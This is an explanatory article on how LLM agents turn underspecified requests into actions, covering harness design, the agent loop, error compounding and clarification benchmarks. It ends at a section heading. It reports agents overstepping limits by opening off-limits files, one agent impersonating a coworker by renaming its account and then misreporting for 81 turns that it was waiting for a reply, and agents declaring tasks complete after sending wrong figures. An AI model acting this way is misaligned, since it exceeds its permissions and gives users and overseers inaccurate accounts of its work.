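# How LLM-based agents plan and act on underspecified goals, and where they fail

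## Agents, their parts, and what an underspecified goal is

An LLM-based agent is a system in which a large language model (LLM), a program that generates text, works through a task. Software around the model shows it the request and the state of its surroundings, carries out the actions it proposes and returns the results, repeating this cycle until the run ends. Coding assistants such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex work this way, as do systems that browse the web or process office documents. People instruct these agents in everyday language and seldom specify every detail of what they want.

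Suppose a manager types, "Tidy up last quarter's sales report and send it to the team." An assistant who has worked there for years might need nothing more, but the request leaves an agent with at least five open questions: what counts as tidy, which file is the report, whether the quarter is fiscal or calendar, who is on the team, and whether the new version may overwrite the original. The agent can look for the answers, assume them, or ask the manager. If a chatbot assumes wrongly, the user can discard its answer, but an agent may already have emailed the wrong figures to forty people.

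### Model, harness and environment

Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, define an agent by five operations around a task objective: perception, upkeep of state, reasoning and decision, action, and adaptation to feedback. This definition excludes a script that runs the same steps whatever happens, as well as a single question put to a model. They treat a deployed agent as a model plus a harness, which is the software that assembles the model's input, runs its tool calls and decides when the run ends. Anthropic makes the same distinction in its glossary for Claude Code, where Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it. Some papers call the harness a "scaffold", but Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* keeps "scaffolding" for the layer that shapes the model's behaviour, such as the system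 prompt and the tool descriptions.

A model without a harness answers one prompt and stops, with no memory of earlier calls. De Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, lists four things the harness must add: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; an interface to tools; management of what enters and leaves the model's input; and at least one control that works whether or not the model follows instructions. In the sales report example, a read-only setting on the folder would be such a control, but a line in the prompt against overwriting files would not, because it works only if the model follows it. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness also determines where state is kept, when validation runs and how the agent recovers from failures, so two agents built on the same model may handle the same request differently. An *evaluation* harness is a separate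 program that runs agents on test tasks and grades them.

The environment is whatever the agent can read or change, such as files, mailboxes, databases and web pages. A tool is an operation that the harness offers the model, such as "read file" or "send email". In a tool call, the model outputs a tool's name and arguments in a structured form, and the harness runs the tool. The context window is the text that the model can read at one step. The trajectory is the full record, in order, of what the model read, wrote and did in one run.

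### The parts of an agent

Perception turns the request and the environment into input the model can read, in this case the manager's sentence, a folder listing and the opened report. In planning, the model chooses an interpretation of the request and the steps to carry it out, such as "fix the formatting, save a copy, email it". In tool use, it chooses a tool and the tool's arguments. Action is the resulting change in the file or mailbox. Memory carries information from one step or session to the next, either in the context window or in external storage. Orchestration divides work among several models or agents and passes the goal between them, as when one agent edits the report and another sends it.

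Much of this division dates from 2023. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) presented a framework called CoALA, which borrowed from older symbolic systems such as Soar. Those systems stored rules that paired a condition with an action (if the room is below 70 degrees and the furnace is off, turn on the furnace), and a decision cycle picked the rule to apply. CoALA keeps the cycle, puts a language model at the centre and describes an agent along three dimensions. The first is memory, with a working memory for the current cycle and long-term stores for past episodes, facts and procedures. The second is the action space, which consists of external actions that affect the world and internal actions that retrieve, reason over or store information. The third is decision-making, in which the agent proposes candidate actions, evaluates them, selects one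 and executes it. Perception falls under what CoALA calls grounding. Guo and colleagues record that two surveys from the same year used similar lists. One listed profile, memory, planning and action, and the other listed brain, perception and action. Orchestration became more prominent later, as harnesses began to route work among several models.

An agent's parts are functions, and one function can be spread across several pieces of software. Guo and colleagues place perception both in the interface that collects observations and in the component that selects and formats them for the model. If an agent edits the wrong sales report, you can't tell from the edited file alone whether the model chose badly or the harness cut the folder listing short.

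### Underspecified goals

An underspecified goal is a request that does not settle everything needed to do what the user wants. *QuestBench* (2025) defines this exactly for reasoning problems that ask for the value of one target variable. Such a problem is underspecified when the facts supplied are not enough to work out that value. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds on this definition. It defines the feasible space as every complete assignment of values to the variables that is consistent with the known values and the constraints linking the variables. The target is known if it has the same value in every assignment in that space; otherwise, the problem is underspecified. The problem's degree, *k*, is the size of the smallest set of unknown variables whose values would settle the target in every case.

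Suppose the target in the sales request is "which quarter's report goes to which team". Two possible quarters and three possible teams give six feasible outcomes. Learning the quarter leaves three, and learning the team as well leaves one, so *k* = 2.

Ordinary requests do not come with a list of variables, and definitions of underspecification for agents refer to actions instead. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) defines a query as underspecified when the query and the available context together do not uniquely determine the intended sequence of actions. By this definition, the same request can be underspecified in one office and clear in another, where the folder holds only one sales report and the company has only one team. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) starts from the prompt instead, removing information from it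 and testing whether agents can recover it. An advantage of this approach is that it includes the step of looking up the missing information, which an agent can also get wrong.

A request can be ambiguous, allowing several readings, or it can be missing information the agent needs. "Last quarter" is ambiguous because it could refer to either of two calendars. Permission to overwrite the original is missing because nothing in the request addresses it. Pu and colleagues use "underspecification" only for missing information, and She and colleagues treat ambiguity as a property of language, distinct from underspecification. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 48 agent tasks, groups both under one heading. That is more convenient here because in either case the agent has to pick an answer that the request does not supply.

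Evidence is mixed on whether ambiguity or missing information harms agents' performance more. When Pu and colleagues replaced details with vague phrases such as "the file", an agent running Gemini 3 Flash solved 19.2% of the tasks in at least one of three runs, compared with 29.6% when they deleted the details. The vague phrases often led agents to make confident but wrong assumptions. In AM-Bench, however, missing information lowered success more than ambiguity did.

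### Four kinds of gap

Pu and colleagues sort gaps into four kinds by the role of the missing information. They derived these kinds by examining 33 tasks set in a simulated software company and noting which gaps made agents fail or diverge.

| Kind of gap | What is unsettled | In the sales-report request |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The result wanted and what counts as finished | Does "tidy" mean cleaner formatting, corrected figures or a shorter text? |
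| Input | The data or object to use | Which of several similar files is the report? |
| Context | The background needed to interpret the request | Fiscal or calendar quarter? Who is "the team"? |
| Constraint | The limits on how to act | May the agent overwrite the original? |

These categories overlap. Whether a company uses fiscal quarters is background knowledge, and therefore context, but it also changes which input file is needed. Huang and colleagues treat inputs as part of context, so they have three categories. They also define "constraint" more narrowly, as permitted actions, rules on access and approval, and material that must be preserved. In LHAW, a constraint can also be a threshold or a method, such as what makes a customer a "top" customer. A finding about constraint gaps in one benchmark therefore may not hold in the other.

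### Which gaps do harm

Many gaps are harmless because the agent can fill them. It might list the folder and find only one sales report, or infer an obvious default, such as keeping the report in its existing file format. LHAW accounts for this when choosing which pieces of a prompt to remove. A language model rates each piece 0, 0.5 or 1 for criticality (whether a wrong value would make the task fail) and for guessability (whether the agent could recover the value). The priority for removal is criticality × (1 − guessability). An essential input file that the agent could find by listing a directory has a priority of 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, while an essential output filename that nobody could guess has a priority of 1.

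These scores are only predictions, so Pu and colleagues then run agents on each altered task. They record the terminal state of every run, meaning which of the task's checkpoints it passed. With *c* successful runs and *S* the set of distinct terminal states, the classes are:

- *outcome-critical*, if *c* = 0: every run fails without the information;
- *divergent*, if *c* > 0 and *S* has more than one member: the outcome varies from run to run;
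- *benign*, if *c* > 0 and *S* has exactly one member: since all runs ended alike and at least one succeeded, all of them did.

When every run fails in the same way, the shortened request may be a different task rather than an underspecified one. For example, cutting "find all users aged 18 to 34" to "find all users" produces a clear but different request. Agents complete it as written, and the original checkpoints mark the runs as failed. A language-model judge identifies such cases as new tasks, and the researchers discard them.

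If the manager's tidy report has to follow a house template that no file or message mentions, every run would fail and the gap would be outcome-critical. If the folder holds a draft and a final version with similar names, some runs would pick the draft and the gap would be divergent. If the folder holds only one report, the gap would be benign. The test handles permission to overwrite less well. If no checkpoint covers the original file, the gap counts as benign, because runs that destroy the file and runs that preserve it end in the same terminal state.

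The labels also depend on the agent. On tasks from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, the five models that Pu and colleagues tested solved at most 14% of outcome-critical variants in any of three runs without help from a user, and at least 90% of benign ones. The separation was weaker on code repair, where GPT-5.2 solved none of the outcome-critical variants but Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45%. "Outcome-critical" is best read as "these agents failed in these runs". The class sizes don't show how often ordinary requests contain serious gaps, because the procedure was designed to remove the details that mattered most. Of 233 altered tasks from the simulated company, 146 were outcome-critical and only 15 were benign.

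A model's defaults can satisfy many requirements that a prompt leaves out. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) omitted plausible requirements from prompts for tasks such as travel advice and checked whether the output met them anyway. In 41.1% of cases, the models met the omitted requirement more than 98% of the time. The share was 70.7% for format requirements and 22.9% for conditional ones, such as a weather warning that only some trips need. We can infer little about current agents from these percentages, because the models are now old and were answering single prompts. Instability is the more lasting concern. When a model changed version, large drops in how often it met a requirement were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones, so a harmless omission can start to matter even if the request stays the same.

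Vague requests are also a normal way of working. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real sessions with coding agents, identifies three types of user. One type is "vague requesters", who underspecify tasks and leave decisions to the agent. These users may be asking the agent to guess.

### Scoring a run

Researchers measure the effect of missing information by comparing an agent's performance on the altered task with its performance in the full-information condition, where the task includes everything the agent needs. For the sales report, the full-information version would specify the file, the edits, the recipients and the rule on overwriting.

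Huang and colleagues score each run 0 or 1 on completion (whether the agent did the work) and on compliance (whether it kept within the limits). Success is the product of the two, so a run must pass both. In one run, an agent set directory permissions correctly and produced the required file, but it also opened a user access profile and an audit packet that were off limits, so it scored 1 for completion and 0 for compliance. Another agent broke no rule but skipped a required validation step, so it scored 0 for completion and 1 for compliance. Compliance is judged against the limits in the full-information version, even when the agent never saw them. A low compliance score can therefore mean that the agent broke limits it was never given rather than disobeyed instructions.

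Clarification here means asking the user for information or permission that the task needs. An agent that stops for clarification scores 0 on completion if no reply comes, even if the question was sensible.

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, distinguish two kinds of damaging action, both covered by the term "overstep": actions on the wrong object, such as editing the previous year's report, and actions with a wider effect than the task requires, such as reformatting every file in the folder.

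Agents also vary from one run to the next, and two measures handle this differently. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds. Pass^k, which Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced for work that demands reliability, such as customer service, is the chance that all *k* succeed. If a task has *c* successes in *n* runs, the estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)  and  pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

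where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* runs from *a*, and zero if *b* is larger than *a*. Researchers then average over tasks. A comparison from AM-Bench, worked out here for three tasks with three runs each, shows how far the two can part:

| | Successful runs | Mean success | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1 of 3 on every task | 33% | 100% | 0% |
| Agent B | 3 of 3 on one task, none on the others | 33% | 33% | 33% |

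Agent A is the better choice if someone can check three attempts and keep the good one, but Agent B can at least be trusted with one kind of job. The manager with the sales report sends her request once, and an email cannot be taken back, so pass@3, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds, overstates her chance of success. If each run succeeds half the time, independently of the others, pass@3 is 87.5%, while pass^3, the chance that all three succeed, is 12.5%.

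## The loop that turns a request into actions

When the manager sends her request about the sales report, the harness starts its loop of model and tool calls. According to *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw run broadly the same loop.

### One step of the loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's Codex turns a request into actions. The harness first assembles the input, which contains general instructions for the model, tool definitions, the permissions that apply, any standing instructions from the developer or user, the current folder, and, last, the user's message.

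The model then writes reasoning and, usually, a tool call, such as a request to read a file. The harness carries out the call, appends the reasoning, the call and the result to the input, and queries the model again. Because the model retains nothing between queries, Codex resends the history every time, or a condensed version once it grows too long.

The loop ends when the model writes a message to the user instead of a tool call. That message may report finished work or ask a question, and either way control returns to the user. One pass through the loop is a step. OpenAI calls everything from the user's message to the reply a "turn", and one turn can include hundreds of tool calls.

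The code for this is short. In Ark, a small coding agent that Valente (2026), in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, built for teaching and research, the loop takes 18 lines, fewer than the instructions to the model. In outline:

```
history = empty
repeat, up to a maximum number of steps:
    input  = instructions + tools + request + history
    output = model(input)
    if output has no tool call:
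        return output to the user
    result = run(output.tool_call)
    add output and result to history
stop with an error: step limit reached
```

The harness in this outline checks only whether the model has called a tool and whether any steps remain. The model therefore decides when the task is done, and nothing compares the work with what the user wanted.

Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, gives a formal version. Leaving out the uncertainty estimates that Matsnev adds, the model produces reasoning *r_t* and an action *a_t* at step *t*:

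(r_t, a_t) ~ π(· | g, H_t, o_t),  where H_t = {(o_i, r_i, a_i)} for i = 1, …, t − 1.

Here *g* is the goal as the user worded it, *o_t* is the latest observation, and *H_t* is the history of earlier observations, reasoning and actions. The policy π is the model's probability distribution over possible outputs. The sign ~ means the output is sampled from that distribution, which is one reason the same request can lead to different actions on different runs.

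### From ReAct to current agents

Alternating reasoning and action goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). Before then, researchers had mostly used language models either to reason or to act. In chain-of-thought prompting, a model wrote out its reasoning but had no way to check facts, while models that issued actions wrote out little reasoning.

ReAct enlarged the agent's set of actions from *A*, the operations that affect the environment, to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the space of language. An action in *L*, called a "thought", changes nothing outside the model and produces no observation, but it stays in the context and influences later steps. The environment can therefore test a thought such as "last quarter is Q3" only through the actions that follow from it.

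Yao and colleagues showed their main model, PaLM-540B, a few sample runs written by people, without retraining it. Its success rate exceeded that of earlier trained systems by 34 percentage points on ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks, and by 10 on WebShop, a simulated online shop. On tasks that needed facts from Wikipedia, ReAct beat chain-of-thought prompting at checking claims (60.9% against 56.3%) but fell slightly behind at answering questions that combine several facts (27.4% against 29.4%). In a sample of failures on those questions, invented facts accounted for 56% of the chain-of-thought failures and none of ReAct's. However, ReAct made more reasoning errors and sometimes repeated the same steps without making progress.

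*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) finds that interleaving thoughts with actions did not cause these gains, and attributes them to the close similarity between the sample runs and the test tasks. This criticism matters less for current agents, which don't have to rely on sample runs; Ark's instructions, for example, contain none.

Current agents keep the loop but differ from ReAct in three ways. The first is native tool calling, in which the model fills in a structured form, whereas ReAct's harness had to extract actions from ordinary text. Ark still uses a text format, and Valente gave up on two open-weight models partly because they did not follow that format reliably.

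The second is reasoning that models learn in training. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) asked models to keep a running sum of numbers looked up in a list. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete even four steps in one answer. Its reasoning counterpart, R1, completed over 100, and GPT-5 completed over 2,100.

Runs have also become much longer. Yao and colleagues found that more than seven steps did not help on their questions that required combining several facts. The test suite in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) has 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, although most of those times are estimates.

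### The sales report in eight steps

In all these designs, the user's request usually enters the loop once, as a message at the start. The harness resends it unchanged at every step, and everything added after it comes from the model or the environment. A user who is watching can interrupt with a correction, but the manager is in a meeting and isn't watching.

Suppose it is 20 October and her company's financial year starts in July. "Last quarter" means July to September, which the company calls Q1, but the agent assumes calendar quarters.

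| Step | Model's reasoning | Tool call | Result added to the history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It is October, so last quarter is Q3. | List the reports folder | Four files, from "sales_Q1" to "sales_Q4" |
| 2 | Fix the formatting of the Q3 report, save a copy and email it. | Read "sales_Q3" | The report, with columns for January, February and March |
| 3 | Keep the original safe. | Save a copy in the "final" folder | Error: no such folder |
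| 4 | Use the reports folder instead. | Save as "sales_Q3_tidy" | Saved |
| 5 | Make the headings and tables consistent. | Edit the copy | 14 changes made |
| 6 | Find the team's addresses. | Look up "sales team" | 12 addresses |
| 7 | The Q3 report is ready. | Email the copy to all 12 | Sent |
| 8 | The task is complete. | None | The loop ends |

In its final message, the agent tells the manager that it has tidied the Q3 sales report and sent it to the team. The report it sent to those twelve people contains figures from January to March.

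The mistake begins in perception, when the agent combines the date with its own idea of a quarter. The plan at step 2 fixes this reading by replacing "last quarter's report" with "the Q3 report", which leaves out the question of which calendar applies. The tool call then puts the assumption into a filename. From then on, the history contains the model's references to Q3 alongside the manager's original words, so later steps have two descriptions of the target, one of them wrong.

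The agent received one error message, at step 3, and dealt with it at once. It also had two clues to the larger mistake, but neither produced an error message. A finished Q4 report is odd in October if Q4 means October to December, and a calendar Q3 report should not have columns for January to March.

### What the environment can correct

Here, *g* is the request the manager typed and *g\** is what she actually wants. The environment produces the next observation from its own state and the agent's action, not from *g\**, so the mail server returns "sent" whether she wanted the July figures or the January ones. A failed command returns an error because it breaks a rule of the file system, whereas emailing the wrong report breaks no such rule.

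The environment can still contain evidence about *g\**, such as the month columns or a page on the company's financial year. *ACCORD* (2026) argues that agents should use such evidence to settle underspecified requests. It also points out that tools return information in a form that suits the tool, so the decisive fact can be buried in a long response, or a success code can leave out the resulting state.

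Sometimes the response doesn't even show that the service misread the request. In *SilentProbe*, Ye and Dang (2026) sent a commercial search service four versions of a query that filtered by seniority and number of employees. With the employee range written as "51,200", the format the service expected, it returned 28,417 results. With "51-200" it returned 160,884, exactly as many as with no range, so the service had evidently ignored the employee filter. Every response had the standard success code and no error field.

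Agents often fail to act on contrary evidence, even when it is plainly visible. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, evidence contradicting the error appeared in the trajectory before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. When agents did change their plans, they typically chose a different next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem. The exact percentages are uncertain because a language model annotated the runs, and the researchers report no check of its annotations against those of humans.

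Wang and colleagues describe a run similar to the sales report example, in which an agent at a simulated software company had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where some code was. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

A reviewer who sees the whole run faces a similar difficulty if they don't know what the user wanted. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, gave a monitoring model the opening part of coding agents' runs and asked it whether each run was already beyond recovery. The monitor caught 3% of the failures that came from ignoring a requirement when it was given only the task's name, and 22% when it was also given the task's core requirements. For failures caused by obstacles in the environment, the requirements made little difference (38%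 without them, 42% with them). The requirements for these tasks were written down, but when a request is underspecified, the missing requirement may be known only to the user.

### How errors accumulate

Suppose each step is correct with probability 0.99, errors are independent, and the agent never repairs one. The chance of completing 100 steps without an error is then 0.99^100 ≈ 0.37. In general, *t* steps succeed with probability *p*^*t*, and Sinha and colleagues derive the length *H* at which the success rate falls to *s*:

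H = ln(s) / ln(p), rounded up.

With *p* = 0.99, the probability of success falls below one half at 69 steps. With *p* = 0.999, it does so at 693 steps, so a small gain in accuracy per step allows a much longer run. The eight steps of the sales report would all succeed 92% of the time at *p* = 0.99.

In practice, errors are correlated. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, found that coding agents made a wrong step 3.0% of the time after a correct one and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. Some of this difference may come from hard tasks, where errors would cluster even if one didn't cause the next. Sinha and colleagues tested for a causal effect by planting errors in the models' histories. Models not trained to reason then made more errors of their own, while reasoning models largely did not.

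It is less clear whether success generally falls faster than the formula predicts. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), Qwen3 30B solved 75.8% of short tasks but only 22.2% of tasks about four times as long, below the formula's prediction of 0.758^4 ≈ 33%. However, the average across all ten models fell only from 76.3% to 50.5%, while the formula predicts about 34%. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) treats the formula as a useful baseline rather than an established law, and suggests that long runs tend either to go well or to go badly wrong.

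Agents can also repair their errors. Zhao and colleagues found that in 71% of successful runs, the agent had recovered from at least one error. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, coding agents overlooked their mistakes in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time, because failing tests and error messages exposed what their reasoning had missed. Agents operating a computer through a terminal usually noticed their mistakes, but they got less useful feedback and solved only 19% of the tasks.

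An agent can still complete long runs reliably if it repairs most of its errors. If a step goes wrong with probability ε and the agent repairs the error with probability *d*, the chance of a good result after *t* steps is (1 − ε(1 − d))^t. With ε = 0.01 and *d* = 0.9, a run of 100 steps succeeds about 90% of the time, compared with 37% without repair. This calculation still assumes that errors are independent.

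*d* does little to offset a misreading of the request, because agents usually start repairs after a visible problem. Rahman and colleagues found that when nothing was visibly broken, agents caught their first mistake in only about one run in seven. The researchers may also have missed some misreadings, because they counted a step as wrong only if it was wrong on the evidence available at the time. If the sales report had no month columns and the folder held no Q4 file, choosing Q3 could have been counted as correct.

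It is therefore clearer to give the interpretation its own term. Let *q* be the probability that the agent acts on the right reading, including any correction it makes in time. The chance that the manager gets what she wanted is then

q × (1 − ε(1 − d))^t.

If *q* is 0.7, the 100-step run above succeeds about 63% of the time. Flawless execution would raise that only to 70%.

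## Perception: reading the request and the environment

Whether an agent acts on the correct interpretation of a request depends first on what the model's input includes, and then on how much weight the model gives the request relative to the rest of that input.

### What the agent reads

The manager's request is twelve words long. By the time the agent opens the sales report, those words are a small part of the context window, which also holds the tool descriptions.

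A model learns what it can do from its tool descriptions. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) prints the description of a tool called "ask_user". The description includes a field for the question, an optional field for context, and advice to use the tool when the task is ambiguous or the agent needs specific details. Without such a tool, an agent can ask only by ending its turn.

Agents that operate apps read screenshots, a structured list of on-screen elements, or both, according to *OmegaUse* (2026). To click on something, the model must turn an instruction and a screenshot into a position on the screen. In *Towards GUI Agents* (2026), the model outputs an action and a box with coordinates from 0 to 1,000. The output counts as correct if the action is right and the centre of the box lies inside the target.

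Current models are good at locating interface elements on ordinary screens. The 27-billion-parameter model in *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) scored 97.5% on ScreenSpot-V2, which covers general interfaces, and 76.6% on ScreenSpot-Pro, which uses high-resolution professional software. Each target in these tests comes with an instruction, so the scores measure whether an agent can find the "Send" button but not whether it has attached the right report.

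### Gaps that exploration can fill

An agent can fill many gaps in a request by exploring its environment, such as by listing folders, opening files, or querying databases. It cannot fill the others this way because only the user knows the answers. The manager's request contains both kinds of gap.

| Open question | Where the agent could look | What may remain for the manager |
|---|---|---|
| Which file is the report? | The folder listing | Which of two similar drafts she means |
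| Fiscal or calendar quarter? | The company's finance pages, the months in the report | Her own usage, if it differs |
| Who is "the team"? | The address book, last quarter's email | Whether to include a new colleague |
| What counts as tidy? | Earlier reports | Her taste |
| May the agent overwrite the original? | The folder's settings | Whether she minds |

The last row is easy to get wrong, since the settings show only whether the agent is able to overwrite the file.

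Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, give the example of a customer who asks an airline's agent for a later flight. One agent asks about the customer's preference but also asks for a ticket number it could have looked up. Another looks up the reservation and the available flights but books the wrong flight without asking what "later" means.

Li and colleagues sorted 19,022 events from individual steps in τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. Of these, 89.1% concerned information about the world, such as bookings and company rules, and 10.9% concerned information from the user. The smaller share may still cause many of the failures, because an agent can look up every fact correctly and still book the wrong flight if it never asked about one of the user's preferences.

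The prompt in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) handles the distinction with a plain rule: ask about the user's intent, and do not ask for data that tools can retrieve. Li and colleagues calculate it instead. Their model proposes *K* interpretations of the goal and, for each interpretation *k*, estimates a probability distribution *p_k* over the next action. Let *p̄* be the average of these distributions and *H* the entropy, which is zero when one action is certain and grows as the probabilities spread out. Then

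H(p̄) = [H(p̄) − (1/K) Σ H(p_k)] + (1/K) Σ H(p_k).

The part in square brackets measures how much the interpretations disagree about what to do. If it exceeds a threshold, the agent asks the user. The final term measures the doubt that would remain even if the agent knew the right interpretation. If only that term is high, the agent consults its tools, and if neither is high, it acts.

Suppose the model considers two readings of "last quarter" equally likely and, under each, is certain which file to open. The final term is zero and the bracket equals one bit, the maximum for two readings, so the agent would ask the manager. Disagreement between readings is a sign that the request is unclear, but the agent may not need the user to clarify it. In this case, a finance page may state the company's financial year.

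The method still helped when the agent was the small model Qwen3-8B. Average success on τ-bench rose from 17.4% without the method to 22.9% with only checks against tools, 25.2% with only questions to the user, and 28.2% with both. Checks alone didn't improve success on retail tasks (15.7%, against 16.8% without the method), but did about as well as the full method on airline tasks (30.0% against 29.3%). There were only 50 airline tasks, so the difference between the two domains is uncertain.

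Exploration also uses tokens (pieces of text). In AM-Bench, context gaps led agents to use 66,600 more tokens on average than in the full-information condition, without raising success. Huang and colleagues suggest that agents used some of these extra tokens to locate and compare data sources.

Other gaps in a request appear only after the agent starts work, and some never appear at all. *AmbiBench* (Sun, Li et al., 2026), a set of 240 phone tasks, distinguishes choices that an app displays from settings that it fills with a default. An agent ordering a Filet-O-Fish meal will see the choice of drink, but it can reach the checkout without opening the menu where the user would have chosen "no ice". Because an agent that accepts defaults may be right by luck, the benchmark's simulated users have preferences that differ from the defaults. This makes the test harder than everyday use, where people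 often want the default.

### Following the scene more than the request

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, tested how much agents rely on the request by removing it. They took 400 moments from recorded runs in three text environments: ALFWorld (household tasks), ScienceWorld (simple experiments) and WebShop (online shopping). They replaced the task description with "xxxx" but kept the history, current observation and available actions. Five models each gave ten responses per moment, and the prompt allowed them to ask a question instead of acting. GPT-5.6-Sol acted in 81.3% of its responses in ALFWorld, 36.7% in ScienceWorld and 94.6% in WebShop.

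Models generally acted more often when the scene suggested a next move, such as putting down an object after carrying it to a shelf. In ALFWorld, GPT-5.6-Sol acted 99.7% of the time in such states, but 28.9% of the time when it still had to choose an object or a destination. Some models acted even after noting that the task was missing. On a page selling curtains, Qwen3.5-Plus noted that the prompt did not state the user's goal, assumed from an earlier click on "grey" that the user wanted grey curtains, and bought them.

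That inference is reasonable. The recorded runs originally had a task, and Liu and colleagues removed its wording but left the earlier clicks, which are evidence of what the user wanted. The "xxxx" test shows that agents will act without a readable request, but not that they act wrongly when they do.

A further experiment avoids this problem by starting each run from the beginning with a damaged request. In ALFWorld, "put a kettle in the shelf" became "kettle shelf". A ScienceWorld task that assigned hot results to a red box and cooler ones to a green box lost the colours, and WebShop requests acquired conflicting requirements, such as two different sizes. If an agent asked about the missing requirement, it received the full request. In a third condition, agents had no means of asking. GPT-5.6-Sol attempted 150 tasks per environment in each condition:

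| | Success, full request | Success, damaged request | Success, damaged and unable to ask | Runs without a question when asking was possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 94.7% | 90.0% | 94.0% | 100% |
| ScienceWorld | 84.0% | 52.0% | 35.3% | 78.7% |
| WebShop | 36.0% | 31.3% | 31.3% | 100% |

Failing to ask questions did little harm in ALFWorld, where a damaged request such as "kettle shelf" is still easy to interpret. In ScienceWorld, by contrast, GPT-5.6-Sol failed 62 tasks with the damaged request that it completed with the full one, and it asked no questions on 59 of them. Judging from the success rates, it did the reverse on another 14 tasks, so some of the 62 failures may be due to chance. The difference in success rate between runs where the agent could ask questions (52.0%) and runs where it couldn't (35.3%) is better evidence that asking helps.

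Liu and colleagues suggest that training produces this behaviour. A model that learns from recorded runs can often predict the next action from the scene alone, so it can fit the recordings without using the request. They fine-tuned seven open models and found that attention to the task description generally fell during training, while attention to the current observation rose. They then substituted a new task for which the recorded action was wrong. In ALFWorld, Qwen3-8B still chose the recorded action in 0.6% of responses before training and 14.3% after, while Ministral-8B's rate rose from 6.0% to 55.0%. Training on examples that restate the task did not solve the problem. One model trained this way correctly wrote that two phones belonged in the safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer.

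Their remedy lends the explanation some support. For each recorded response, they compute

ρ = L_new / L_original,

where *L* is the model's prediction error for that response under a similar but different task (new) or under the real one (original). If the model ignores the task, ρ is close to 1. They add a penalty to training whenever ρ falls below its value at the start. With this penalty, Qwen3-8B kept the wrong action less often, and its average success on unfamiliar kinds of task rose from 42.5% to 47.6%.

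These training experiments cover only open models of up to 32 billion parameters, so they cannot show why GPT-5.6-Sol behaves as it does. They also measure whether a model adapts to a new task, which is a different skill from asking about an unclear task.

### The same request in different words

Agents can fail on a complete request because of its style. *Lost in the Request* (Chen, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) used one language model to rewrite requests in several styles, including formal, casual, indirect and rambling, and a second to reject rewrites that changed what the user wanted. On 90 email tasks from WorkBench, a simulated workplace, each run three times, GPT-5.6-Terra succeeded 90.7% of the time with the original wording and 78.5% with formal wording. The share of runs with no tool call rose from 0.4% to 12.2%, while unwanted changes to the workplace data fell from 8.9% to 4.8%.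 This suggests that the added failures came mostly from the agent doing too little rather than doing the wrong thing.

Indirect requests, which hint at what the user wants, lowered success by 10.7 points. The agent still nearly always made some tool call, but its calls matched the required ones less well. On ToolTalk, another set of tool-use tasks, indirect wording cut success from 52.4% to 29.9%. Casual wording had no significant effect on success in either set.

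Chen and colleagues attribute the losses to requests that name the action less explicitly. In "Delete Anna's email", the main verb names the action. "I would be grateful if you could delete Anna's email" moves that verb into a subordinate clause, and "Anna's email is cluttering my inbox" omits it. On WorkBench, the original verb remained the main verb in 31.1% of direct rewrites, 15.5% of formal ones and 4.7% of indirect ones.

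Rambling rewrites are an exception to this pattern. They kept the main verb slightly less often than formal ones (14.4%) but lowered success by only 1.9 points, which could be chance. The verb's position therefore can't be the whole explanation, and Chen and colleagues did not vary it on its own. The rewriting instructions may have contributed, because they suggested openings such as "Could you please confirm" for the formal style, and an agent can answer a request for confirmation without doing anything. The count of runs with no tool call comes from a single model and includes any in which the agent replied with a question.

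In practice, it is hard to change the style of a request without also removing information. Of the 90 indirect rewrites for WorkBench, 26 failed the checks, mostly because rewrites that hid the action often also lost the detail identifying which record to change.

The wording of a request can determine what the model reads. When GPT-5.6-Terra answered questions about an email archive and a keyword search selected the emails, rambling requests lowered its accuracy by 26 points because the extra words pushed the relevant email out of the top five results. When a search model trained to weight terms selected the emails, accuracy fell by 3 points.

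### Searching instead of asking

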